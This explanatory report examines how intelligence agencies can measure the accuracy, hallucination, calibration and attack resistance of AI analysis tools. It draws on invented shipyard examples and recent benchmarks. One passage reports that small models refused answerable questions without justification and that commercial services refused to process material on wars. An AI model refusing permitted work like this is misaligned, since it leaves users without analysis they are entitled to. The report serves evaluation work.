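# Measuring the reliability of AI analysis tools in government: accuracy, unsupported claims, calibration and resistance to attack

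## What these tools do and what it means to measure them

Intelligence agencies and other parts of government now use large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a request) to search files, summarise reports and draft analysis. An analysis tool combines the model with a search system, a set of standing instructions known as prompts, and the screen where an analyst types questions. Measuring the tool's reliability means finding out how often its answers are right, how often they contain claims its sources do not support, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how these results change when someone feeds it false or doctored material. The methods come largely from machine-learning research, forecasting and computer security. Agencies have to adapt them to work where the right answer may be unknown for months, secret, or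 both.

### From fragments to an assessment

A counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and military planners cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so they delegate to an intelligence service the work of collecting information (through agents, photographs and intercepts) and interpreting it.

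Intelligence synthesis, which belongs to the second half of that job, combines many reports of differing reliability into one written assessment. For example, an agent may pass on something he heard from a colleague, a satellite photograph may show part of what he described, and a newspaper, possibly under government control, may give a different version. The analyst has to decide which of these to believe and how far, work out what follows if those are all true, and write the result so that a reader who will never see the original material can act on it.

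### How a tool gets from a question to an answer

On its own, a model answers from patterns it learned in training. It has no access to last week's reporting, and a commercial model should have no access to classified reporting. Tools for analysts therefore commonly use retrieval. The tool searches a store of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which drafts an answer from them.

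An invented example shows the steps. An analyst asks whether the Velmark naval shipyard is working again after a fire in March. Three reports in the store are relevant. In Report A, an agent with second-hand access describes a plan to recall the yard's welders in April. Report B is a satellite image from 20 April that shows cranes moving over the main dock. Report C, a local newspaper article from 2 May, describes a second fire that closed the main dock again.

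Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, and indexes them. Many systems index by meaning as well as by wording. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Errors can enter at this stage. Someone may have failed to load a document, or the software may cut between a claim and its caveat, leaving the agent's account in one passage and the note about his poor record in the next.

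The tool then turns the analyst's question into a query, compares it with the index and returns the best matches, such as the top ten. Sometimes it rewords the question, and it may lose a date or a place name in doing so. Report C calls the place "the northern yard" and never uses the name Velmark, so it ranks fourteenth and the model never receives it. This error, a missed document, is probably the hardest for an analyst to catch by reading the answer, because an answer based on two reports looks just as complete as one based on three.

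Next the tool puts the instructions, the ten passages and the question into a single input, and the model writes its draft a word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. Retrieval helps because the passages make some continuations far more likely than others, but the others remain possible. So the draft may misstate a passage, for example by turning Report A's plan to recall the welders into "the yard recalled its welders". Or it may invent a link, such as "the welders returned to finish the frigate in the main dock", which joins Reports A and B through a frigate that appears in neither. A rule against joining reports would prevent such links, but the purpose of synthesis is to join reports.

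The tool can also express the wrong level of confidence when it writes the draft. If it writes that the yard is "almost certainly" back at work, it generated those two words the same way as the rest of the sentence. Unless the designers built a separate calculation for confidence, no step weighed an agent's second-hand report against a photograph.

The tool adds citations at or near the end of the process. Some tools have the model write a source number as it drafts, while others match each finished sentence to the closest passage afterwards. Either way, a citation can point to a real report that does not support the sentence. For example, the frigate sentence might cite Report B, which exists and mentions cranes. A busy reader who sees the citation but does not open the report will become more confident in the sentence without good reason.

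### What is in use, and what is public about it

The best-documented American tool is Osiris, which the CIA built for open-source material, meaning unclassified information that is public or on sale. Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* reported in 2023 that the agency planned a chatbot that would summarise such material and give citations. By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it, according to ABC News' *Takeaways*. It wrote annotated summaries and took follow-up questions. It ran on several commercial models, but the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, would not tell Fortune (2024) who made them. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director, adds that the system relies on data that human specialists had curated over decades. A good score for Osiris would therefore partly reflect those specialists' work.

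The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, has a chatbot called ChatDIA. Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* describes it as the first of its kind on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the government's top-secret network. The agency deployed it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December. Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, has since said that his staff are adapting it to work with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with less supervision, and with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside systems (ExecutiveGov, *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*).

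In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor, in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), interpreted this to mean that no human was involved in the writing. The press accounts do not give the report's subject, how good it was, or whether anyone checked it before it went out. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that these would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, though Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor reported that they would be in every analytic platform within two years, while Defense One gave the timing only as "coming years". Ellis expects officers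 to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Officials have offered more praise than figures. Mulchandani called Osiris "an absolute home run" in an interview with Fortune, the same month he compared generative models to a "crazy, drunk friend" because they make things up. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Maverick Era* (2026) credits ChatDIA with saving analysts hundreds of hours, but time saved does not measure accuracy, since an analyst who accepts a wrong summary also saves time. ExecutiveGov reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and satellite imagery, has a task force to track the return on its AI spending, but that return can also be calculated without counting errors.

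There appears to be no published error rate for Osiris, ChatDIA or whatever produced the CIA's report. They may have been tested, since results on classified systems would normally be classified too, but outsiders cannot tell a well-tested tool from an untested one. Privacy International, a campaign group critical of the agencies, complains in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that they are sometimes eager to signal that they use AI but always careful about revealing how. The complaint looks fair, at least about performance figures.

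### The existing definition of good analysis

Agencies can judge these tools by existing standards for analysis. US intelligence has had written standards since 2007, in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Their current structure dates from *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Several of the nine correspond closely to the errors in the shipyard example. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly (the directive sets a scale of probability terms for this), and keep underlying information separate from assumptions and judgments. They must also weigh alternative explanations, argue clearly, explain changes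 from earlier analysis and make accurate judgments. The other two standards cover relevance to the customer and the use of visual material. An answer that omitted Report C would fall short of the requirement to use all available sources, and the invented frigate would fail the requirement that relevant information support every judgment.

The directive also requires each agency to run a programme that reviews its analytic products against the standards, and to report on it annually. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products, according to its public summary, *IC Analytic Standards*. But a tool that answers questions all day produces much text that never becomes a product yet shapes what an analyst writes, and a review of finished products would catch the tool's errors only if they remained in those products. Gerald McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (Belfer Center,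 June 2024) considers more broadly how AI tools affect analysts' ability to meet the standards, and recommends amending them.

### What to test, and when

A vendor will usually have benchmark scores for its model. A benchmark puts set questions to a system and scores the answers by fixed rules. These scores are useful for choosing between models, but they describe only one component of the tool. In the shipyard example, the model could have been excellent and the answer still wrong, because the search left out Report C. With Osiris, it is not obvious which model's score an analyst should look up.

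A tester can test the whole tool by typing in a question as an analyst would and grading the answer, or test the model alone by giving it the right passages and grading its answer. Both tests are worth doing. If the model answers correctly when a tester supplies Report C but wrongly when the tool has to find it, the fault is in the search, and a better model will not fix it.

The timing of a test matters as much, because a single test before purchase shows only how that version of the tool performed on those documents and questions. Afterwards the supplier updates the model, staff add new collections of reports, and analysts start asking about a different country. Any of these can quickly cause drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. AFCEA reports, for example, that the DIA is connecting older datasets as part of the work on its new AI platform, for which ChatDIA is the gateway.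 A test of ChatDIA from December 2025 would therefore describe a rather different system. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that his agency will take "smart risks" and "course correct" because a risk-free approach does not exist (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). That policy is defensible if an agency counts its tools' errors often enough to notice when they rise and a correction is due.

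Testers need to measure four properties separately. Accuracy is the share of a tool's answers that match the reference answers, which the testers accept as correct. A hallucination is a statement that the tool presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its sources. Calibration is how closely the tool's stated probabilities match how often its judgements prove right. Adversarial robustness is how well the tool keeps working when someone tries to deceive or manipulate it.

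A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, even within a single sentence. Suppose the analyst asks who paid for the repairs at Velmark, and the tool answers: "The navy paid for the repairs (95 percent confidence; Report A)." The navy did pay, and the answer matches the testers' reference answer, so it passes on accuracy. But Report A is about welders and says nothing about money, nor does any other passage the tool retrieved. The claim is therefore unsupported and counts as a hallucination, even though it is true. A tool that answers this way may name the wrong payer next time and still cite a report.

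A tool's output can also be faithful to its source but false. This happens if the agent in Report A was lying about the plan to recall the welders and the tool repeats his account as fact.

Measuring calibration requires many answers. Testers would have to collect perhaps a hundred that the tool marked as 95 percent certain and check whether about 95 were right. To test robustness, they might plant a forged document in a test copy of the document store, one that names an insurance company as the payer, and ask the question again.

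The arithmetic is easier to follow with fixed numbers for one tool. The tool and its results are invented. It answers analysts' questions from a store of reports, as in the Velmark case, and its testers have given it 500 questions with known answers. It gets 430 right and 50 wrong, and it abstains (declines to answer) on the other 20. Its accuracy is 430 out of 500, or 86 percent, if abstentions count against it, and 430 out of 480, or 89.6 percent, if they are excluded. Directive 203 gives some reason to count them, since it tells analysts that they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". On the other hand, 20 more guesses could have meant 20 more errors. The 430 correct answers may also include any number like the one about the navy, because the testers compared each answer with the reference and did not open the reports it cited.

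## Why a successful demonstration says little about routine use

The vendor of this invented tool could demonstrate it with ten of the 430 questions it answers correctly. An agency's managers would see ten right answers out of ten, but a much worse tool could produce the same result, since a vendor needs only ten questions that reliably work. This doesn't require dishonesty, because anyone with half an hour in front of a director will show what works, including agency staff presenting software they built themselves. The presenter usually also picks the documents, the wording of the questions and the person at the keyboard.

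### What ten successes can show

Suppose instead that the agency draws ten questions at random from those its analysts asked last month, and the tool gets all ten right. Its failure rate could still be high. If a tool fails on a share p of questions, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)^10. At a failure rate of 26 percent, that chance is about 5 percent. Testers conventionally rule out any failure rate that would give such a good result less than 5 percent of the time, so ten successes in ten rule out only failure rates above 26 percent. Statisticians call this figure the 95 percent one-sided upper limit. Twenty successes in twenty lower the limit to 14 percent. Getting it below 5 percent takes 59 successes in a row, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299.

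The invented tool fails to give a correct answer 14 percent of the time, if abstentions count as failures. It would still answer ten random questions in a row correctly in about 22 percent of attempts (0.86^10 ≈ 0.22).

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Ten questions about the Velmark shipyard might all depend on whether the search finds Report C. They would then mostly succeed or fail together, and ten successes would provide little more evidence than one. If the vendor picked the questions, the limits do not apply.

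### The best of several rehearsals

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a tool gets a particular question right 60 percent of the time. A live demonstration would fail four times in ten, but a vendor who records five rehearsals has about a 99 percent chance of getting at least one good run to show, because the chance that all five fail is 0.4^5, or about 1 percent.

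On some tasks, an AI tool's score varies widely from one run to the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, includes a task on reimbursing expenses. One Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone choosing one run of each model to demonstrate could make either one look better.

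Over a whole set of questions, rehearsal usually helps less than the 99 percent figure implies, because a tool tends to get some questions right every time and others wrong every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on 500 software-repair tasks. The best agent solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in an average run. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have solved 99 percent of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 76.2 percent. It solved 49.1 percent of the tasks on all five attempts, compared with the 10 percent or so expected if every task had the same chance.

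Two smaller experiments show how much this depends on the model. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, on 50 computer tasks, with five attempts at each and a low reasoning setting. Astra completed 87.2 percent of tasks on an average run and 88.0 percent when only the best attempt at each task counted. Those figures imply that 42 tasks worked every time, two failed once and six never worked. Showing only the best attempts would therefore raise the success rate by less than one percentage point, but a presenter could avoid failures altogether by choosing tasks from the 42 that always worked. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, and ran it five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied. A film of its best runs would show 31 successes out of 32, but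 a user who needed it to succeed every time could rely on it in only 15 scenarios.

Retrying works well in programming, where automated tests can show which attempt worked. An analyst with five drafts about Velmark has no such test and would have to read the reports to know which draft to keep.

### Documents, operators and audiences

A demonstration store might hold a few hundred clean, well-labelled reports, including Report C under the name Velmark. A working store also has bad scans, duplicates, missing files and places that appear under three different names. These problems will reduce a language tool's performance by different amounts in different agencies. The clearest military examples of this effect come from image recognition.

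In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well under perfect conditions. It first received data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said that with the second sensor's data the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

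The public account does not name the program or give the number of images or the accuracy in favourable conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which change lowered the accuracy. Despite the headline, the 90 percent was a level of confidence, not a measured success rate, and it is unclear how it was calculated. Military Times has since written that the 25 percent occurred "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a change of data within a test. The case is old and concerns an image classifier, so it does not provide an error rate for today's language models. It is still a clear example of a system that worked in the conditions its builders had prepared for and gave no warning when those conditions changed.

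The same Military Times article gives figures for Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. A successful demonstration on a clear day would have given a buyer little reason to expect that drop.

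A tool's results can depend as much on the user as on the documents. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and tried to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly used internet search or what they already knew. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Simulated users scored better than real ones, and their scores were a poor predictor of the real users' scores. The models (GPT-4o,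 Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and trained analysts may well ask better questions than members of the public. But a presenter who has practised for a week and knows what the tool needs is much more like the researchers who supplied the full scenario than a routine user is.

A presenter who rehearses a demonstration also learns which wording works and uses it every time, whereas forty analysts in an office will each word the request differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of each instruction that kept its meaning. Many models coped well when the researchers deliberately made software tools fail, but some lost accuracy when only the phrasing changed. The newest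 models were modestly better at handling rewordings. Over the two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy did.

Presenters also leave out the adversary, since nobody in the room has planted a forged report in the store.

A flawed answer can still impress an audience that cannot check it. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, software generated plans of attack about 400 times faster than human staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives 10 seconds against 16 minutes, or about 100 times faster; the difference may come from the software producing more plans. Everyone present could see the speed, but Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and some proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.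 Only someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast would spot that mistake. A director watching a demonstration of an intelligence summary usually has not read the underlying reports, and so could not spot its errors either.

### How far the set-up can move a score

A formal benchmark removes some of these choices, but the testers still have to choose a harness, the software around the model that controls which tools it can use and what it keeps in memory between steps. A recent result shows that this choice can have a large effect on benchmark scores.

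ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules by trial and error. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. A model that takes 100 actions to complete a level where the human baseline is 10 receives (10/100)^2, or 1 percent, for that level (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A total score of 62.7 percent therefore does not mean that the model solved 62.7 percent of the games.

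On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on games the foundation keeps private. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives both scores for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
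| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. This score measures how Astra compares with other models under equal conditions. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The higher score therefore measures what Astra can do with its maker's own memory management. Each score is the best from six settings. At the "high" setting, which produced the 99.9 percent, Astra scored 54.8 percent with the Standard harness.

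OpenAI had already defended its own settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too. With its reasoning kept and older material summarised, it scored 38.3 percent. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because its products work the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely agreed. He accepts general settings if every customer can use them and the tester reports them, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

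That rule exists because tuning to known questions may not carry over to new ones. In the foundation's early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation also released a program that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves. It treats the public games purely as a demonstration and leaves scores on them off its official leaderboard.

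When a test score is reported, the conditions behind it are easily lost. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8, still a very large improvement. TNW also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five published figures after the launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed when they revise one.

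An agency needs results from the harness its analysts will use. If its classified network cannot support the provider's memory features, a score that depends on those features does not measure the system the analysts will have. Neither number can be used to predict how well Astra would summarise reports about a shipyard.

### What a demonstration is good for, and what to add

A successful demonstration is good evidence that a capability exists. If a tool correctly synthesizes three conflicting reports it had not met before, it can do so at least sometimes, which a low average score might hide. A buyer who took GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3 percent as the model's ceiling would have underestimated it. Watching a skilled operator also helps an agency see what good use looks like and what it might gain from training its staff. A failed demonstration is informative too, because a tool that fails on the vendor's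 questions, with the vendor's expert operating it, is unlikely to do better in routine use.

An agency deciding whether to deploy a tool needs evidence about ordinary use, so it has to make the choices that the vendor made for the demonstration. It should draw the questions from its analysts' real requests and keep them from the vendor until the test, partly to prevent contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data). About 60 questions is a sensible minimum if the agency hopes to show a failure rate below 5 percent, and the tool must then answer all of them without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit of the estimated rate to about 8 percent.

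The agency should also set the model version, the harness and the number of runs in advance, then report every run, including crashes and timeouts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeated independent runs before declaring one system better than another, and warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. Five runs of the same 60 questions produce 300 results, which show how consistent the tool is on those questions but can't replace testing it on more of them.

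Analysts with the training the agency plans to give should type the questions in their own words. Part of the test should use documents as they normally arrive, and part should use a document store that the testers have deliberately damaged. The testers could remove Report C, blur a scan or change the spelling of Velmark in half of the reports, and compare the scores with those from the undamaged store. The Air Force would have learned more from its test if it had changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles one at a time.

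Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before a system moves from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements for systems that have less human supervision. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone. On that reasoning, an agency would need much stronger evidence for a tool that sends out reports by itself than for one whose drafts an analyst checks against the sources.

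## Building test questions with known answers

An agency building its own test has to find out what its analysts ask the tool and then establish the right answers. In intelligence work the second step is harder, because analysts mostly ask about things nobody on their side knows for certain.

### From analysts' requests to a test set

Testers start by listing the tasks that analysts give the tool. They can read a few hundred requests from its logs and sort them into types. They can then ask the analysts which tasks they no longer give it, because people soon stop using a tool for work it does badly, and those tasks disappear from the logs.

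Next the testers decide how many questions of each type to include. Suppose the 500 questions for the invented tool followed the proportions in the logs.

| Task | Share of requests | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one report | 70% | 350 | 322 | 92% |
| Summarise several reports | 20% | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| Draw a conclusion from conflicting reports | 10% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

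The overall accuracy is 86 percent, as before, but the tool fails on four in ten of the questions that most resemble analysis. Fifty questions are also too few to measure its 60 percent accuracy on that task with any precision. The testers could instead use 200, 150 and 150 questions for the three tasks. At the same accuracy on each task, the tool would answer 391 of the 500 correctly, or 78.2 percent. The testers can then calculate the figure for ordinary use by multiplying each accuracy by that task's share of real requests and adding the results: 0.7 × 92 + 0.2 × 78 + 0.1 × 60 = 86 percent.

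The questions should also vary by region, language, type of source and difficulty. Four regions, three languages, four source types and three levels of difficulty make 144 combinations, so 500 questions would give only three or four to each. It is more realistic to include enough questions in each language and each region, and to accept that some combinations will be missing.

Testers should judge difficulty from the question itself, for example by how many reports the answer has to combine. If they keep only the questions that the current tool gets wrong, almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

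An expert then writes a reference answer for each question. For the Velmark shipyard, the expert would write that cranes were moving on 20 April, that a newspaper reported the main dock closed again on 2 May, and that the recall of the welders was only a plan. A bare "no" would be a poor answer. The expert also lists the passages that support each point and gives the date on which the answer was correct, since later reporting may change it. Finally, the expert lists the errors that would make an answer unacceptable, such as treating the planned recall as something that happened.

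A second expert should answer the same question from the same documents before seeing the first expert's version, because people who review a finished answer tend to accept it. When the two disagree, a third person can decide, or the testers can drop the question. The testers should count the disagreements, because a question that divides two experts will produce an unreliable score for any tool.

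Some questions should have no answer in the documents. The simplest way to make one is to take an answerable question and remove the reports that answer it from the test copy of the store. Someone then has to check that no other report in the store contains the answer. Other questions can have a false premise, such as one that asks when Velmark's second dock reopened if the yard has only one. The correct response to either kind is to abstain or point out the mistake. Testers should score these questions separately from the other 500 and look at both scores, because a tool that always declined to answer would get all of these right.

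### Where the right answers come from

Finished assessments are the easiest reference answers to obtain, because an agency already has thousands of them, with their sources attached. A tester hides the assessment, gives the tool the underlying reports, and compares its draft with what the analysts wrote. The score measures agreement with the agency, even where the agency was wrong. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. A tool that doubted the weapons existed would have failed a test based on that estimate. Testers also have to remove every later document that repeats the assessment, or the tool can copy it.

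Past events provide answers that do not depend on the agency's opinion, but the model's training data may include the outcome. Telling the model to ignore what it learned does not reliably work. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research in which instructions to "pretend not to know" an outcome failed to simulate real ignorance. Testers can ask each question several times with no documents attached and drop those the model gets right. This removes the obvious cases, but a model with partial knowledge of the events may still favour the correct answer.

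Test writers who invent a dossier, such as the Velmark reports, know every fact in it and can plant exactly the contradiction they want to test. No model can have seen the outcome. But invented dossiers are less realistic, because writers tend to produce a tidy puzzle in which every document matters, whereas most of the material in a real file is irrelevant. Changing the names, dates and outcomes in real reports is more realistic, but it takes longer and may leave enough clues for a model to recognise the original.

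When no outside fact settles a question, the agency can fall back on expert consensus. If two experts each spend an hour on each of 500 questions, the test set takes 1,000 hours, or about 25 person-weeks, plus time to resolve disagreements. The experts may also agree on a wrong answer, because people with the same training and the same files can make the same mistakes.

If test questions cover real events that happened after a model's training data ends, the model can't recall the answers and the test writers don't have to invent a scenario. Li and colleagues used the war in the Middle East that began in late February 2026, after the training cutoff of every model they tested. They chose 11 points in the conflict between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, three to five for each point. At each point, the models received only news that was already public.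 The models reasoned more dependably about economics and logistics than about politics among several governments with unclear intentions.

The study illustrates the method well, but it is not a finished test of forecasting and does not claim to be. The paper was finished on 18 March, while the war was still going on, and it notes that for some questions the right answer was "not yet" rather than "no". The turning points were also chosen with some hindsight, since 27 February is an obvious date to pick only for someone who knows that the strikes began the next day. An agency could avoid this by writing its questions on a fixed day each week, before anyone knows which weeks will matter.

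Such questions take a long time to score, and they become outdated. Testers have to wait until December to score a question about whether Velmark will launch a frigate by then, and the supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime. Once a newer model has trained on news from spring 2026, the 42 questions about the war become questions about a past event.

An agency will need several of these sources. Invented dossiers suit questions about conflicting reports, and recent events suit questions about what will happen next. For plain fact-finding, the agency can take the answers from the reports themselves.

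### GeopoliticalQA, a test built from published reports

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) takes that last approach. The benchmark's questions are about what a report says or supports, so nobody has to establish what actually happened. Its 5,525 question-answer pairs cover 415 public, English-language reports on geopolitics and security from 122 publishers, including think tanks, parliamentary research services and humanitarian organisations.

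Gemma, Google's open language model, wrote both the questions and the answers. Software first cut the reports into 55,353 passages. For each report, Gemma read a sample of passages and wrote a profile of what the document could and could not answer. The researchers added this step because an earlier version forced the same kinds of question on every document, so a methodology codebook might get a question about oil prices. Gemma then picked suitable roles from a list of 16, such as sanctions compliance analyst, and wrote up to 20 questions per report from those points of view. A search fetched eight passages for each question, and Gemma either answered from those passages alone, with citations, or replied that the evidence was insufficient.

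The researchers ran Gemma on their own hardware because commercial services often refused to process material about wars and humanitarian crises. Those refusals would have skewed the questions towards safer subjects. An agency that uses a commercial model to write test questions could lose questions on its most important topics in the same way.

Three analysts checked 250 of the pairs, marking each from 1 (broken) to 3 (excellent) on points such as clarity and whether the answer was faithful to the passages. All three marked 100 of these, and they gave the same overall mark in 54 percent of cases. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was low partly because most pairs got the top mark, and raters who nearly always give a 3 will often agree by chance. But the analysts also clearly disagreed about the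 line between "excellent" and "acceptable".

GPT-5.4 agreed with the analysts about as often as the analysts agreed with one another, so the researchers had it mark all 5,525 pairs. It rated 8 percent of the reference answers as broken on faithfulness, meaning the passages did not support them. The researchers then removed every pair that scored 1 on any point, which left 4,980.

The researchers used these 4,980 to compare 15 search systems. Every system put a passage from the right report among its first ten results for at least 93 percent of the questions. Finding every passage the reference answer cited was harder. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, did as well as the best systems that search by meaning. In a separate test on the 250 pairs the analysts had checked, six open models received the right passages and only had to write the answer. The best, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 2.56 out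 of 3. The table gives results by type of question.

| Question type | Pairs in the full set | Cited passages that BM25 found | Flawed answers from Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 3,805 | 89% | 28% |
| Comparative | 696 | 88% | 38% |
| Inferential | 789 | 82% | 47% |
| Risk-oriented | 235 | 78% | 70% |

Answers got worse as the questions required more reasoning, even when the model was given the right passages. "Flawed" covers any answer with an overall mark below 3, including those with minor faults. About 9 percent of Llama's answers got the lowest mark for faithfulness. The 70 percent figure is also much less certain than it looks, because the 250 pairs kept the proportions of the full set, so only about 11 of them can have been risk-oriented.

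Smaller models often declined to answer even when the evidence was there. Mistral-Nemo refused to answer 18 percent of the questions, and most refusals by the small models were unjustified. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would have rewarded this tendency to refuse.

The search results probably overstate how well keyword search works. BM25 was one of the two methods that chose the passages for the reference answers, so the researchers don't rank it as a winner. Gemma also wrote its questions after reading the report, so it usually had the report's own names and terms to draw on. An analyst asking about Velmark has not seen Report C, so they don't know that it uses the phrase "the northern yard".

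Other limits also make these scores a poor estimate of how an agency's tool would perform. The six models are well behind the current best, and each answered only once. The analysts who checked the pairs were the paper's authors and their colleagues. Most importantly, Gemma wrote each question from a single report, so the benchmark hardly tests what happens when two reports conflict. The benchmark is more useful as a method that an agency could apply to its own files to produce fact-finding questions. The agency's experts could then focus on checking those questions and writing harder ones by hand.

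Intelligence files also contain data that text represents badly, such as weekly counts of ships in a harbour. NSPDI's *Testing Time* (2025), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, introduced a benchmark called BEDTime for such time series. The researchers tested whether 13 models could recognise a correct description of a series, tell series apart and write a description themselves. Models that handle only language did worst, models built for time series did better, and models that process both language and images did best, though imperfectly. More time to reason often made the models' judgements more convoluted and less reliable. The results are a year old, but they suggest that any agency could easily check a tool by giving it the same ship counts as a column of numbers and as a chart, and seeing whether the answer changes.

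### What NIST's draft asks of an evaluator

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted general guidance on tests of this kind. It released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for comment on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems.

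NIST's draft best practices for automated AI benchmarks have three stages. In the first, evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then choose benchmarks and record whether each one measures that ability directly or only something related to it. In the second, they design the procedure, run it, track the results and look for bugs. The procedure should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use, control costs and prevent cheating. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft highlights the decision whether to allow internet access as consequential, because a model may find the answers online. In the third stage, evaluators report the uncertainty in their scores and limit their claims to what they tested.

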